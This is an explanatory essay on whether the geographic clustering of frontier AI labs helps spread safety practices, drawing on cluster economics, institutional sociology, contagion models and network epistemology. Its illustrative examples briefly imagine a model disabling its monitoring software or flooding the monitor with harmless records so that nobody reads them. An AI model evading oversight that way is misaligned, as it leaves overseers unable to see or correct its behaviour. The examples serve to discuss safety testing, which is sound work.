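# How the geographic clustering of AI labs shapes the spread of safety norms

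## Frontier labs, clusters and safety norms

A frontier lab is a company, or a unit inside one, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. About a dozen exist, and several of the strongest have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area, within about an hour's drive of one another. In economics, a cluster is a group of firms in the same industry that are close together and share workers, suppliers and investors. Economists have studied clusters for more than a century, mostly to learn how firms pick up each other's inventions and why wages and output rise where firms gather. There is much less research on whether firms in a cluster also pick up each other's safety practices. For an AI lab, a safety practice is something it does to reduce harm from its models, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release.

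Suppose a safety team at a lab in San Francisco adopts a new pre-release test. It checks whether a model will disable the software that monitors it when that software gets in the way of a task, and the team holds back any model that does so too often. A rival lab a mile away might come to run the same test in several ways. Someone there might read a paper about it. An engineer might change employers and bring the test along, which is easier in California because the state does not enforce noncompetes (contract terms that bar people from joining a competitor). Friends at the two labs might discuss it over dinner, or a regulator might require it.

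A rival lab in London or Hangzhou can get a published paper as easily as a nearby lab can, but its staff would find it much harder to meet the other lab's researchers over dinner. It also has a different regulator. How much a distant lab loses by missing those dinners is disputed.

### Where the labs are

Frontier AI is developed in more than one country, but nearly all of the American work is in the San Francisco Bay Area. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, and Meta and Google are headquartered in the wider Bay Area, according to Sherwood News. The table lists the main labs in late 2026, along with larger or notable offices elsewhere that the companies have made public.

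| Lab | Headquarters | Offices elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | San Francisco | London |
| Anthropic | San Francisco | London; a small research office in Zurich |
| Google DeepMind | London | Bay Area, Paris, Toronto, Montreal, Zurich, New York, Tokyo |
| Meta | Bay Area | London |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Bay Area | |
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | Hangzhou | |
| ByteDance (Seed models) | Beijing | |
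| Moonshot | Beijing | |
| Z.ai | Beijing | |
| MiniMax | Shanghai | Recruiting in San Francisco |

Google DeepMind is the obvious exception among the Western labs. Its parent company is Californian, but it has its own headquarters in London and employs around 2,000 people in the UK (City AM, *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*). Google has been in London's King's Cross district since 2016 and plans to buy another building there (Alessi, 2026, *We're expanding our London home in King's Cross*). The San Francisco labs are now expanding there too. OpenAI had about 200 London staff when it took a King's Cross office with room for 544, due to open in 2027 (RTÉ, *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*). Anthropic has more than 200 people in London, about 60 of them AI safety researchers, and TahawulTech's *Anthropic AI plans UK expansion* describes new space nearby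 for around 800.

So London looks like a second, smaller cluster with many of the same companies in it. This complicates the role of distance. A safety test can spread from San Francisco to London within a single company, between two offices that share a manager, and then to a competitor a few streets away.

Within the United States, frontier lab jobs are heavily concentrated in San Francisco. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), a study for the research institute Epoch AI, puts about 85% of job postings at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in the city. That figure probably covers only American postings. An earlier Epoch study, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), found that sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's openings and that nearly half of those jobs were abroad.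 Foreign sales jobs alone would then make up about 15% of the company's openings, so a worldwide figure of 85% would leave no room for researchers in London or anyone in New York. Postings are also a rough guide to where people work, since one posting can lead to ten hires or none.

Frontier labs are much more geographically concentrated than AI work in general. Brookings' *Mapping the AI economy* (2025) found only 13% of American AI-related job postings in the Bay Area, because it counted jobs requiring AI skills at any kind of employer.

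Chinese labs cluster too, but in three cities. Wu, Denain and Ho found that 93% of six labs' job postings with a stated location were in Beijing, Hangzhou or Shanghai, with Beijing well ahead. They suggest that provincial subsidies for local champions may have kept the industry from settling in a single hub. They also found 16 open jobs at MiniMax in San Francisco, so the two countries' clusters are not entirely separate.

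### Why firms gather, and what they learn from their neighbours

The standard account of clusters comes from *Principles of Economics* (1890), by the English economist Alfred Marshall. He wanted to know why trades such as cutlery and pottery stayed in the same towns long after the original reason for settling there, often local coal or good grindstone, had stopped mattering much. He gave three reasons.

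One reason Marshall gave for industries clustering was shared workers. Employers go where they can find people with a special skill, and people with that skill go where many employers need it. He added that a worker and an employer who fall out can part more easily when each has alternatives nearby. AI researchers behave much like the cutlers he described. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* lists 33 publicly reported moves between five labs from January 2025 to late August 2026. The count is deliberately conservative, since most job changes don't make the news.

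Firms in a cluster also benefit from shared suppliers. Once enough firms in a town do the same work, smaller businesses can make a living by selling them specialised tools and services, and can afford expensive machinery because they use it for many customers. The equivalents for AI labs include data vendors, specialist law firms and outside organisations that test models. A testing organisation with two labs as clients learns how both operate, and its staff may well suggest to one what they have seen succeed at the other.

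Marshall's most famous reason was the spread of knowledge. In a town full of one trade, he wrote, the trade's mysteries are "as it were in the air, and children learn many of them unconsciously". People promptly discuss each other's improvements, and workshops build on each other's new ideas. Economists now call it a knowledge spillover when useful knowledge reaches other firms without their paying its originator.

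Proximity is usually said to matter because papers convey written knowledge but not all the know-how needed to apply it. A document can set out a safety test's questions, scoring rule and pass mark. It can't hold much of what makes the test work, such as how hard to push a model before concluding that it lacks an ability, or how to tell a safe model from a broken test setup. People mostly learn these things by working beside someone who already does them well. Marshall gives an example from the cloth trade, in which skills moved with the people who had them, but only in part. Flemish immigrants taught the English to weave woollens, but for a long time afterwards English weavers still sent their cloth to the Netherlands for finishing and dyeing.

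The same example shows that people who leave a cluster can take its know-how with them. Marshall observed that English mechanics had taught people in almost every part of the world to use and even build English machinery. He also thought that the railway, the printing press and the telegraph were already easing the difficulties of isolated firms. A London lab that hires three people from San Francisco may gain most of the know-how that a San Francisco lab gets from its neighbors.

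A bigger problem with applying Marshall's account to AI safety is that the workshops he described copied improvements that made them money. A better loom pays for itself, whereas a safety test takes up staff time and may delay a launch. Staff at a rival lab who hear about the test over dinner may learn how to run it, but the conversation gives them no particular reason to do so.

### Techniques, policies and norms

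Given that gap between means and reasons, it helps to separate three things that can spread from lab to lab. A technique is a way of doing something, such as the monitoring test. A policy is a written commitment to do it, for instance in a frontier safety framework, the document in which a lab publishes which abilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. A safety norm is a shared expectation among people in the field that a lab ought to follow the practice, with some social penalty for a lab that ignores it.

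A lab can copy another lab's safety policy without adopting the norm behind it. For example, a rival across town might copy the San Francisco team's policy word for word, with the same test and threshold, but then fix its launch date and leave two days for testing. If the model failed, a manager might rerun the test with an easier setup until the model passed, and the launch would go ahead without complaint from the staff. The two labs' published policies would be identical, but the rival would not hold the norm, because nobody there would have faced even mild disapproval for breaking the policy. Sociologists of organisations call this decoupling, where a formal rule exists but daily work carries on separately from it.

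Staff can respond to a breach of a safety norm by resigning publicly. Koopman (2026), in *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'*, reported that an Anthropic researcher left in September 2026 on safety grounds and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". One person's accusation proves nothing about Anthropic's conduct, but the case shows that a lab risks public resignations when some of its staff hold expectations strong enough to quit over. A lab that never hired such people would not face that risk.

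Norms also depend on what each lab expects of the others. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its S-1, the document American companies must file before they sell shares to the public. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but would carry out the rest of the "Pacing the Frontier" proposals only if the whole industry did the same. If he is right, a leading lab is willing in principle to follow the remaining proposals, but they still have no force because no lab yet expects its rivals to comply.

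Matching documents show that a policy has spread, but showing that a norm has spread would require evidence that people object when a lab falls short, and preferably that the lab changes course as a result.

### How organisations come to resemble each other

Marshall explains how neighbours learn from each other, but he says less about why an organisation would adopt something unprofitable. Sociology offers a more useful theory for that question. In *The iron cage revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field are so alike. They called the process that makes them alike isomorphism and distinguished three forms of it.

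Coercive isomorphism comes from political pressure and the need to appear legitimate. If a government requires the monitoring test, or a large customer will not sign a contract without it, every lab under that pressure adopts the test.

Mimetic isomorphism, DiMaggio and Powell's term for organizations becoming alike through imitation, is a response to uncertainty. When nobody knows what works, copying a respected competitor is an easy and defensible choice. AI safety fits this description fairly well, since no lab has a reliable way to prove that a model is safe. Such imitation can spread a poor test as readily as a good one, because the copying lab relies on the other lab's reputation and has not checked the results itself.

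"The Iron Cage Revisited" uses the term "normative isomorphism" for the way professionals make organisations more alike. People who trained in the same places, read the same work and care about the good opinion of the same colleagues bring a shared idea of proper practice to whichever organisation employs them.

Geography should affect DiMaggio and Powell's three forms differently, though they were not writing about geography. Coercion follows legal borders and contracts, so labs in San Francisco and Los Angeles are subject to the same California law. Imitation requires only that a lab can see what its competitor does, and a lab in Hangzhou can read a published policy as easily as one across the street. Professional pressure is the most likely of the three to depend on proximity, because it relies on people knowing each other and caring what the others think. It is also the most likely to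 spread a norm along with the policy.

The Bay Area had something like an AI safety profession before it had frontier labs. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, moved there in 2005, partly to be nearer its donors and potential collaborators. According to Alignment Forum's *The SF Bay Area*, the charity evaluator GiveWell followed from New York in 2013, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours spent a few years there from 2016 before leaving for the UK. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so the labs settled near the safety community at least as much as the community settled near them.

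### Three views of what concentration does

People disagree about how the clustering of AI labs affects safety. One view is that it helps, because researchers who change jobs and mix outside work spread safety practices, and the expectation of following them, from lab to lab. Another is that this closeness leads labs to rely on the same assumptions and methods, so a single flaw affects them all. A third is that location matters little compared with law and competition, since a lab will adopt a costly practice when a regulator demands it or its rivals bear the same cost.

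## The case that concentration spreads safety practices

The case for concentration starts with the fact that staff at neighbouring labs often meet. They can pass on know-how when they do, so a rival can copy a safety practice with less effort than rebuilding it from a published paper. They also learn what other labs do. Once most San Francisco labs run the monitoring test, people at a lab without it will have to explain its absence to friends at the others. On this view, closeness makes a safety practice easier to copy and also supplies the motive that Marshall's account lacked, because going without the practice becomes embarrassing.

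Maskell's *Towards a Knowledge-based Theory of the Geographical Cluster* (2001) explains why falling behind a neighbour is embarrassing. Neighbouring firms that do similar work can observe and compare every difference in how they do it. A firm that trails a distant rival can blame local conditions, such as a shortage of skilled workers, but that excuse is weaker when the rival hires from the same local workforce. Maskell also describes a common argument among cluster researchers that cheating is punished locally. If a firm passes off defective goods as first class, everyone nearby soon hears about it and takes their business elsewhere, and the firm loses access to what its neighbours know.

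In that argument, cheating hurts the neighbours, so they have their own reasons to punish it. But a lab that skips a safety test mostly puts the public at risk. Neighbouring labs might even welcome the precedent, so the penalty would have to come from researchers who care about the test for its own sake. Maskell admitted that cluster research had plenty of case studies but little solid evidence across industries and countries. Economists have since measured the spread of know-how much more thoroughly than the spread of reputational damage.

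### Silicon Valley and Route 128

The best-known case study is AnnaLee Saxenian's *Regional Advantage* (1994), which compares Silicon Valley with Route 128, a corridor of technology firms near Boston. *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions* (Atkin, Chen and Popov, 2022) summarises her argument that engineers in the Valley often met people from other companies, and that the knowledge they exchanged was a large part of why the Valley came to dominate the industry rather than Route 128, where engineers socialised less. It also quotes Tom Wolfe on the bars where young semiconductor engineers went after work to "have a drink and gossip and brag".

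Gossip of this kind can tell a firm what is coming as well as how to do things. Brown and Duguid, in *Mysteries of the Region*, give the example of 3Com, a Valley company that made networking equipment. Its obvious first customers were in minicomputers, the mid-sized machines that Route 128 specialised in. 3Com's managers could tell from what was happening around them that minicomputers would soon decline, so they pursued the personal computer market while their competitors kept fighting over minicomputers. A safety equivalent would be a lab hearing early that its neighbours have stopped trusting a popular test.

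A comparison of two regions can't settle much, because the regions differed in many ways. Some legal scholars, for example, attribute Silicon Valley's openness to California's refusal to enforce noncompetes. Economists needed many more cases and a way to measure how knowledge spreads to find out whether proximity itself matters.

### The dispute over patent citations

In 1993 Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson used patent citations to test whether knowledge stays local. American patent applicants must disclose earlier inventions they know to be relevant, so a citation is a rough sign that one inventor knew of another's work.

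Their main difficulty was that chip designers cite other chip designers, and many chip designers live near San Jose whether or not they talk to each other. So they matched each patent that cited an earlier one with a control patent from the same technology class, filed at about the same time, that did not cite the earlier patent. If the citing patents came from the same city as the earlier patent more often than the controls did, the industry's geography alone could not explain the difference. They began with 950 patents from 1975 and 1,450 from 1980, which had received almost 10,000 citations by the end of 1989. Atkin and colleagues read the results as showing that firms were 3.2 to 7.5 percentage points more likely to cite a patent from their own metropolitan area than expected from the controls.

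In 2005 Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean objected that the technology classes were too broad, since a single class can hold inventions that have little to do with each other. If a narrow speciality is concentrated in one city, controls drawn from the whole class will come from that city too rarely, and ordinary clustering will look like a spillover. When Thompson and Fox-Kean matched on much finer subclasses and also required each control to share a subclass with the original patent, the local effect within the United States disappeared. Jaffe and his co-authors replied that such strict matching left too small a sample, and Thompson and Fox-Kean did have only 2,122 controls for their main result.

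*Knowledge spillovers and patent citations* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2019) repeated the strict test with far more data, using 44,016 patents granted in 1976, 80,495 granted in 2006, and two groups from the years between. For the 1976 patents, 8.1% of citing patents came from the same metropolitan area as the original, against 7.3% of controls, a gap small enough to be due to chance. For the 2006 patents, the figures were 14.1% and 9.4%. Thompson and Fox-Kean seem to have been right about the 1970s, but a local effect appeared afterwards and grew while email and the web were making distance easier to overcome.

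California drove much of that growth, though Kwon and colleagues found the same trend on a smaller scale elsewhere. Their figures also allow a rough check on Saxenian. Among patents that cited Californian patents granted in 1986, 19.5% were themselves Californian, against 14.5% of controls. In Massachusetts the figures were 6.0% and 4.3%. The percentage-point gap is about three times as wide in California, which fits Saxenian's argument. But the proportional gap is similar in both states. Citing patents were about a third more likely than controls to be in-state in California and about two-fifths more likely in Massachusetts, so Massachusetts inventors don't look unusually cut off from one another.

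Better matching doesn't help if patent citations don't track the spread of knowledge. Arora, Belenzon and Lee (2017), in *Reversed Citations and the Localization of Knowledge Spillovers*, examined citations that were unlikely to involve any knowledge passing from the cited invention to the citing one. The results led them to doubt that citations cluster because knowledge spreads locally. They accept that knowledge may well spread locally, but think patent citations are unlikely to capture it.

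Safety research usually appears in papers rather than patents, so it matters whether distance also slows the spread of published science. Belenzon and Schankerman (2010) found that it does in *Spreading the Word*, a study of citations to university patents and scientific publications. Citations to the patents fell sharply with distance up to about 100 miles, a range that covers the whole Bay Area, and also dropped at state borders. Citations to the publications fell with distance too, but state borders had no effect on them. Arora and colleagues' doubts concern patents, but a citation to a paper is also only indirect evidence of what the citing author learned and from whom.

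### Chance meetings, measured by phone

Atkin and colleagues tried to observe the meetings themselves. They used location records that a data company collected from phone apps between September 2016 and November 2017. If a phone spent at least 20 different hours in an office building in one month, they assumed its owner worked there. This gave them about 51,500 workers, and 18,360 offices of patenting firms within 50 miles of Stanford University. They counted two people from different buildings as having met if both spent at least ten minutes of the same half-hour in the same square of land, about 150 metres on each side. Two strangers in the same supermarket would count, so this really measures how likely people are to bump into each other.

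Offices whose workers met more often also cited each other's patents more often. But engineers arrange to see people whose work already interests them, so the citations might lead to the meetings. Atkin and colleagues therefore looked at workers in neighbouring businesses. For example, a caterer might be next door to one technology firm and a medical equipment maker next door to another. Their staff have no professional reason to meet. If they still often end up in the same places, the layout of roads, housing and restaurants must be bringing them together, and it probably does the same for the engineers next door. Atkin and colleagues used these encounters to predict how often the engineers would meet by chance. They counted only neighbours whose industries neither cited nor supplied each other, and only encounters more than five kilometres from either firm, in case the firms had chosen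 their offices for the nearby meeting places.

By this method, removing a quarter of the meetings in Silicon Valley would reduce citations between offices by about 8%. In a simpler comparison, accounting for meetings removed roughly two-thirds of the apparent effect of distance on citations, which suggests that distance matters largely because it keeps people from meeting. The main estimate also held after accounting for workers who had moved from one office to the other, so job changes don't explain it. The researchers think most of the useful encounters are between acquaintances, such as former colleagues who run into each other in a coffee queue.

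This is the best evidence that closeness itself spreads knowledge, but the effect is modest. Losing a quarter of the meetings would reduce citations by less than a tenth. Atkin and colleagues also estimated that if the Valley's 20 most-cited organisations moved away, the firms left behind would cite them about 8% less on average. Citations to Apple would fall by less than 1%, and citations to Stanford by more than 30%. The researchers could not tell whether meetings add to total shared knowledge or only change whose patents a firm cites. They also warn that the Valley's unusually sociable culture may make the effect larger there than in other technology hubs.

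For AI safety, the findings on patents and phones mainly help show how easily labs can copy each other's practices. None of these studies measured whether a firm adopted a costly precaution because its neighbours had.

### Who can use what they hear

Brown and Duguid argue that know-how passes easily only between people who already do similar work. They quote the head of Chaparral Steel, who was happy to give competitors tours of his plant because "they can't take it home with them". The visitors could see everything but couldn't use it without the same working habits.

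People who do similar work for different employers form what Brown and Duguid call a network of practice. New ideas often travel more easily through these networks than within a single company. For example, researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto developed the graphical interface of windows and icons that computers still use. Xerox's engineers, who had no experience with personal computers, did not adopt it, but researchers at Apple who were working on similar problems did.

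Journals and conferences can extend a network of practice around the world, but Brown and Duguid think it is densest where members also share car pools and school runs. Safety researchers in San Francisco fit this description well. A member of one lab's safety team could probably explain the monitoring test to her counterpart at a rival in an afternoon. She may also want the rival to have it, since Brown and Duguid note that scientists are often as loyal to their subject as to their employer. They add that a company that shuts itself off to protect its secrets also loses what it would have learned from others.

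By their argument, the practice might also get stuck inside a lab. Ideas may pass easily between the safety teams of two labs but much less easily from a safety team to the managers in its own building who set launch dates. Xerox failed to use an invention it had paid for, and a lab could likewise employ people who know how to run the monitoring test and still release models without it. *Mysteries of the Region* is an essay built on examples, so it can't show how often this happens.

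### Why a norm may need several adopters

A lab can know how to run a test and still not run it. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) offers a sociological theory of how people come to adopt a behaviour, which distinguishes two kinds of spread. A simple contagion, such as a cold or a football score, needs only one source. A complex contagion needs at least two, because people hesitate to adopt behaviour that is costly, risky or controversial until more than one of their contacts has done so. The number of contacts they need is called their threshold.

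A simple contagion can spread through repeated contact with a single carrier. If each contact passes it on with probability P, the chance of catching it after E contacts is 1 − (1 − P)^E. With a 10% chance each time, ten lunches with one carrier give a 65% chance. A complex contagion depends on the number of sources instead. If its threshold is two, a person won't adopt the behaviour until two of their friends have, however often they have lunch with the first.

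Centola and Macy offer several reasons why people wait for others to adopt a behaviour first, and most of them fit a safety test. Some behaviour becomes less of a disadvantage as others join in, as delaying a launch would if competitors were delaying theirs. Other behaviour needs credibility. In a study from the 1960s, doctors were reluctant to adopt medical innovations until they saw colleagues using them. People may also worry about looking odd until enough others have gone first. They seem especially likely to wait before taking precautions. *Complex Contagions* (2017), a review of a decade of research, points out that networks of casual ties spread HIV rapidly but failed to spread the measures that prevent it.

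Suppose that two of five labs, A and B, have adopted the monitoring test, and that C, D and E will each adopt it once two of their contacts have. If staff at all five labs know each other, C, D and E each have two contacts that run the test, so all three adopt it in one step. If the labs instead form a line from A to E, and staff know only people at neighboring labs, C has just one contact that runs the test, so it doesn't adopt it. D and E have none, so the test spreads no further.

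With a threshold of one contact, the practice spreads along the whole line. C adopts in the first step, D in the second and E in the third.

| | One contact is enough | Two contacts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| All five labs know each other | C, D and E adopt in one step | C, D and E adopt in one step |
| The labs stand in a line | C, D and E adopt in three steps | No further lab adopts |

Living close together saves only two steps for news that the test exists, which needs a single source, but it determines whether a burdensome practice spreads at all. This is the strongest theoretical argument for concentration, because it predicts that closeness will matter most for safety norms, which research on patents can't measure.

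However, the result depends on whether labs respond to the number of adopters or to the fraction of their contacts who have adopted. Researchers usually model adoption thresholds in one of these two ways (*Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion*, 2025). In the handbook chapter *Complex contagions*, Centola (2022) argues that the fraction usually matters when people are looking for legitimacy or trying to coordinate, because each contact who hasn't adopted a behaviour is a sign that it isn't widely accepted.

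The result can reverse if labs respond to the fraction of their contacts that have adopted a practice rather than the number. Suppose two of seven labs run a test, and the rest will adopt it once half their contacts have. If all seven know each other, each remaining lab sees two adopters among six contacts, only a third, so none of them adopts it. If the labs are connected in a line, the lab next to the adopters sees one adopter among two contacts, so it adopts the test, which then spreads to the end of the line. A tightly knit cluster in which most labs don't yet run a test might therefore resist it longer than a scattered group.

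Real labs are also less rigid than the model. One might adopt a test after hearing about it from a single contact because its head of safety likes it. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) allows for such exceptions and reverses Centola and Macy's conclusion. In simulated changes to hundreds of real social networks, adding random ties made behaviour spread faster than adding ties between people who already had a friend in common. In the line of five labs, if a lab with one adopting contact had a 10% chance of adopting in any given month, C, D and E would adopt in turn, each taking ten months on average. The test would reach all the scattered labs, but slowly, in about two and a half years.

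Centola thinks reinforcement can come from distant contacts as well as local ones. A complex contagion needs a "wide bridge", meaning several ties between two groups instead of one. Neighbours tend to have such ties already, which would explain why so many innovations have spread from one place to the next, but online networks can have them too. In 2013 nearly three million Facebook users changed their profile picture within a week to support same-sex marriage, and most did so only after seeing several friends do it. A San Francisco lab with a few hundred staff in London probably has a wide bridge across the Atlantic, but a Chinese lab whose researchers know only one person in California has no such bridge to the labs there.

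### Skipping a test spreads the same way

The main objection is that the same arithmetic applies to bad habits. Suppose A and B have quietly stopped running the monitoring test before launches. If the other three labs each need two examples before they feel safe doing the same, and all five labs are in contact with each other, all three drop the test in one step. If the labs are connected in a line, the habit stops at B because the next lab sees only one example. Research on other kinds of company has found that misconduct can spread between neighbouring firms.

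A defender of concentration could answer that one example might be enough to persuade a lab to skip a test, since skipping it saves time and money. The bad habit would then spread even among labs that are far apart, though more slowly, while the good one would spread only where labs are close, so clustering would matter more for the good habit. But dropping a test that staff believe in also risks resignations and bad publicity, and a manager is in a much safer position if two respected competitors have already dropped it. A lab may therefore need as many examples to drop a test as to adopt one.

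Safety testing probably spreads somewhat more easily than the habit of skipping it, because labs like to publish the tests they run and have little reason to announce the ones they skip. Outsiders may never learn that a lab skipped a test, but friends at neighbouring labs might, and such news is easier to hear within a cluster. Whether the omission embarrasses anyone depends on what people in the cluster already think of the test. If most of them consider it a waste of time, staff at a lab that delays a launch to run it will be the ones who have to explain themselves.

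The threshold model doesn't predict what happens when some labs run a test and others openly skip it. Suppose A and B run the test, C and D skip it, and E knows all four. E then has two examples of each choice. If it just picks the cheaper option, it will skip the test.

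## The case that concentration makes labs think alike

A bad safety practice can spread to every lab in a cluster. Suppose the monitoring test catches a model that switches its monitor off, but misses one that floods the monitor with harmless records until nobody reads them. If all the San Francisco labs copied the test from the same neighbour, they would all miss the second model, and each lab's clean results would reassure the others. Labs that depend on the same methods form a monoculture.

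### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose each of five labs has a 0.2 chance of missing a particular flaw. If they use different methods and err independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2^5, or 0.00032, and the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.67. If all five use a single method, they catch the flaw together or miss it together, so both chances are 0.2. On average one lab misses the flaw in either case, so sharing a method changes only how the misses are distributed.

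Labs can also fall between these extremes. If three San Francisco labs share a method while a London lab and a Hangzhou lab each have their own, the five labs have three independent methods between them.

| Independent methods among five labs | Chance that all five miss the flaw | Chance that at least one misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.00032 | 0.67 |

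Uniformity is worse where labs can catch each other's errors. Suppose all five labs use a flawed training technique, and any lab that found the flaw would alert the others. Disaster then requires all five to miss it, which is 625 times as likely with one shared method as with five independent ones. But a shared method is safer where one lab's failure is enough for disaster. A model that helps someone make a dangerous pathogen can do its harm whichever lab released it, and the chance that at least one lab releases such a model is 0.2 with a shared method and 0.67 with five independent ones.

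The example assumes that every method is equally good, but the labs might all copy the best one, which would lower the chance of a miss. The example also assumes that a lab that finds a flaw tells the others. Neighbours are probably quicker to pass on a warning, but if they all use the same method and it misses the flaw, none of them will have a warning to give. Distance doesn't guarantee independent errors either, since researchers in London and Hangzhou read many of the same papers as those in San Francisco.

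### How a cluster comes to watch only itself

In *Hot Spots and Blind Spots*, Pouder and St. John (1996) offer a theory of how clustered firms come to think alike. They call a fast-growing cluster of competing firms a hot spot, and argue that hot spots pass through three phases: origination, convergence and reorientation.

A cluster often begins with one successful start-up, whose location is partly a matter of chance. Employees then leave to found rivals nearby. In Silicon Valley in the 1960s, 31 semiconductor firms started up, and most could trace their origins to Fairchild Semiconductor. The shared workers and suppliers that Marshall described, along with informed investors, then make it cheaper for the next firm to start there. Frontier AI has followed a similar pattern, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

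The managers of these firms resemble each other from the start, because they tend to have similar training and taste for risk. They also find it much easier to learn about a rival across town than one across the country. They hire its former staff, use its suppliers, read about it in the local paper and see its new building go up. Pouder and St. John cite a finding that 80% of semiconductor production engineers who quit a job in Silicon Valley moved to another local firm. At first, watching their neighbours shows managers exactly what they have to beat, so the hot spot produces a growing share of the industry's innovations.

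In the convergence phase, rents and salaries rise until the cluster no longer has a cost advantage, but its managers go on watching each other. No manager can keep track of every competitor, so those in a hot spot concentrate on local firms and neglect distant ones. Managers elsewhere narrow their attention in different ways. One might follow the companies with the largest market share, while another follows those that sell to a particular kind of customer, so they overlook different things. In terms of the five-lab example, clustering reduces the number of independent methods.

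Pouder and St. John call the result a macroculture, a set of beliefs that top managers share across companies. DiMaggio and Powell's three pressures then strengthen it locally. For example, recruits from the same university define problems the same way, and venture capital firms expect a certain kind of plan before funding a company. Innovation slows as firms imitate each other more.

Reorientation follows an outside shock, such as a new technology or a new kind of competitor. Clustered firms notice the shock later than others because they have been watching each other, and respond more slowly because they depend on the same local suppliers and partners. Even after they notice it, managers may interpret it to fit their old beliefs. In Pouder and St. John's example, Detroit's carmakers kept treating Japanese competitors as no threat while American buyers waited six months or more for a Honda.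 Surviving firms have to change their structure and often their managers, and the region rarely regains its lead in that industry.

Pouder and St. John tested none of this themselves, but set out 15 propositions for other researchers to test. Their evidence that hot spots decline comes from a handful of places, including Detroit, Route 128 and Minneapolis, while many of the other clusters they name were still growing or holding steady. In 1996, shortly before the internet boom, they listed Silicon Valley among the regions that had suffered. Their theory allows a region to recover through a different industry, which makes the theory harder to disprove.

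Brown and Duguid blame the failure of Route 128's minicomputer firms partly on the firms' habit of comparing themselves with each other, which left them unable to respond to the personal computer. Yet they also say that 3Com's managers saw the same change coming because of what they picked up locally in Silicon Valley. So being in a cluster can also help firms see change early, perhaps when the firms are different enough to notice different things.

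The theory concerns products that firms want to sell, so applying it to AI safety takes some care. Frontier labs can hardly overlook a distant rival's model when anyone can try it on the day of release. They could more easily overlook the rival's safety work, much of which happens out of sight. A safety blind spot might also last longer than a commercial one. Detroit's carmakers eventually learned from their sales figures, but a lab whose tests miss a dangerous behaviour may get no signal until the model does harm.

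### The Ruhr

Germany's Ruhr, long a centre of coal and steel, is the usual example of a cluster whose close ties became a handicap. In *The weakness of strong ties*, the economic geographer Gernot Grabher (1993) studied what he called the region's lock-in. Firms, public institutions and a shared way of thinking were so tied to coal and steel that they helped preserve those industries and slowed the growth of new ones.

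Government policy had a similar effect. A study of the region from the late 1950s to 2015 by Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt, 2021) found that the earliest policies aimed to maintain coal and steel and to cushion social hardship. The Ruhr is therefore an imperfect example of a blind spot. People who knew that mining was in decline could still have wanted to keep miners in work, so the delay may have been partly a choice.

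An AI cluster could become locked in to its usual way of building frontier models for the same mixture of reasons. If that way proved unsafe, staff, investors and local officials would all have something to lose by admitting it. Some might fail to see the problem, and others might see it and keep quiet. More varied opinions would help the first group see the problem but would do little to get the second to speak up.

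### When sharing results does harm

Even researchers with nothing to protect can settle on the wrong answer if they share too much. The philosopher Kevin Zollman illustrated this in his 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* with an example of four medical researchers and a new treatment. The new treatment is better than the old one, but the researchers don't know that. Each estimates the probability that it is better and tries it only if that estimate is above 0.5. The old treatment is already well understood, so using it teaches them nothing about the new one.

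The two most optimistic researchers try the new treatment, and both get slightly discouraging results. Each result had a 0.4 chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 0.6 chance if it is worse. All four researchers hear both results and update their beliefs.

| Researcher | Probability before the trials | Probability after hearing both results |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33 | 0.18 |
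| Second | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| Fourth | 0.66 | 0.46 |

By Bayes' rule, each bad result multiplies a researcher's odds by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The fourth researcher started with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, or 1.94. Two bad results cut them to 0.86, a probability of 0.46, so she gives up. Nobody is now trying the new treatment, and the group has abandoned it for good. If she had known only her own result, her odds would have fallen to 1.29, a probability of about 0.56, and she would have run another trial. The chance of two bad results in a row is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so this outcome isn't rare.

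Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. In one, the researchers formed a ring and each saw only their two neighbors' results besides their own. In another, everyone saw everyone's results. The ring found the better option more often, because a run of bad luck discouraged only a few people at a time and somebody usually kept experimenting. The fully connected group was much faster when it got the right answer. For groups of up to six, Zollman tried every possible network and found the same trade-off between speed and reliability.

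Something similar could happen to a new safety method. Suppose two San Francisco labs try out a way of reading a model's intentions from its internal workings, and both get poor results. Researchers often don't publish failures, but they do talk about them, so within a week every lab in the city might have dropped the idea. A London lab that hadn't heard about the failures might run a third experiment and get the method to work.

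Zollman's result is fragile. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, repeated his simulations with a wider range of settings. In the original, the old option succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, so they were extremely hard to tell apart. In their simulations of groups of ten, with each researcher running 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%.

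The advantage also shrank as groups grew. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring always found the better option and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds and the connected group took 20. Limiting communication helped noticeably only when there were few researchers, each round produced little data and the options were almost equally good; otherwise it just slowed researchers down.

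AI safety may meet those conditions. There are only about a dozen frontier labs, each has a limited number of models to learn from, and it is often hard to tell whether one safety method works better than another. But this argument treats each lab as a single researcher. If every safety researcher counts separately, the group is much larger and the case for keeping people apart is weaker.

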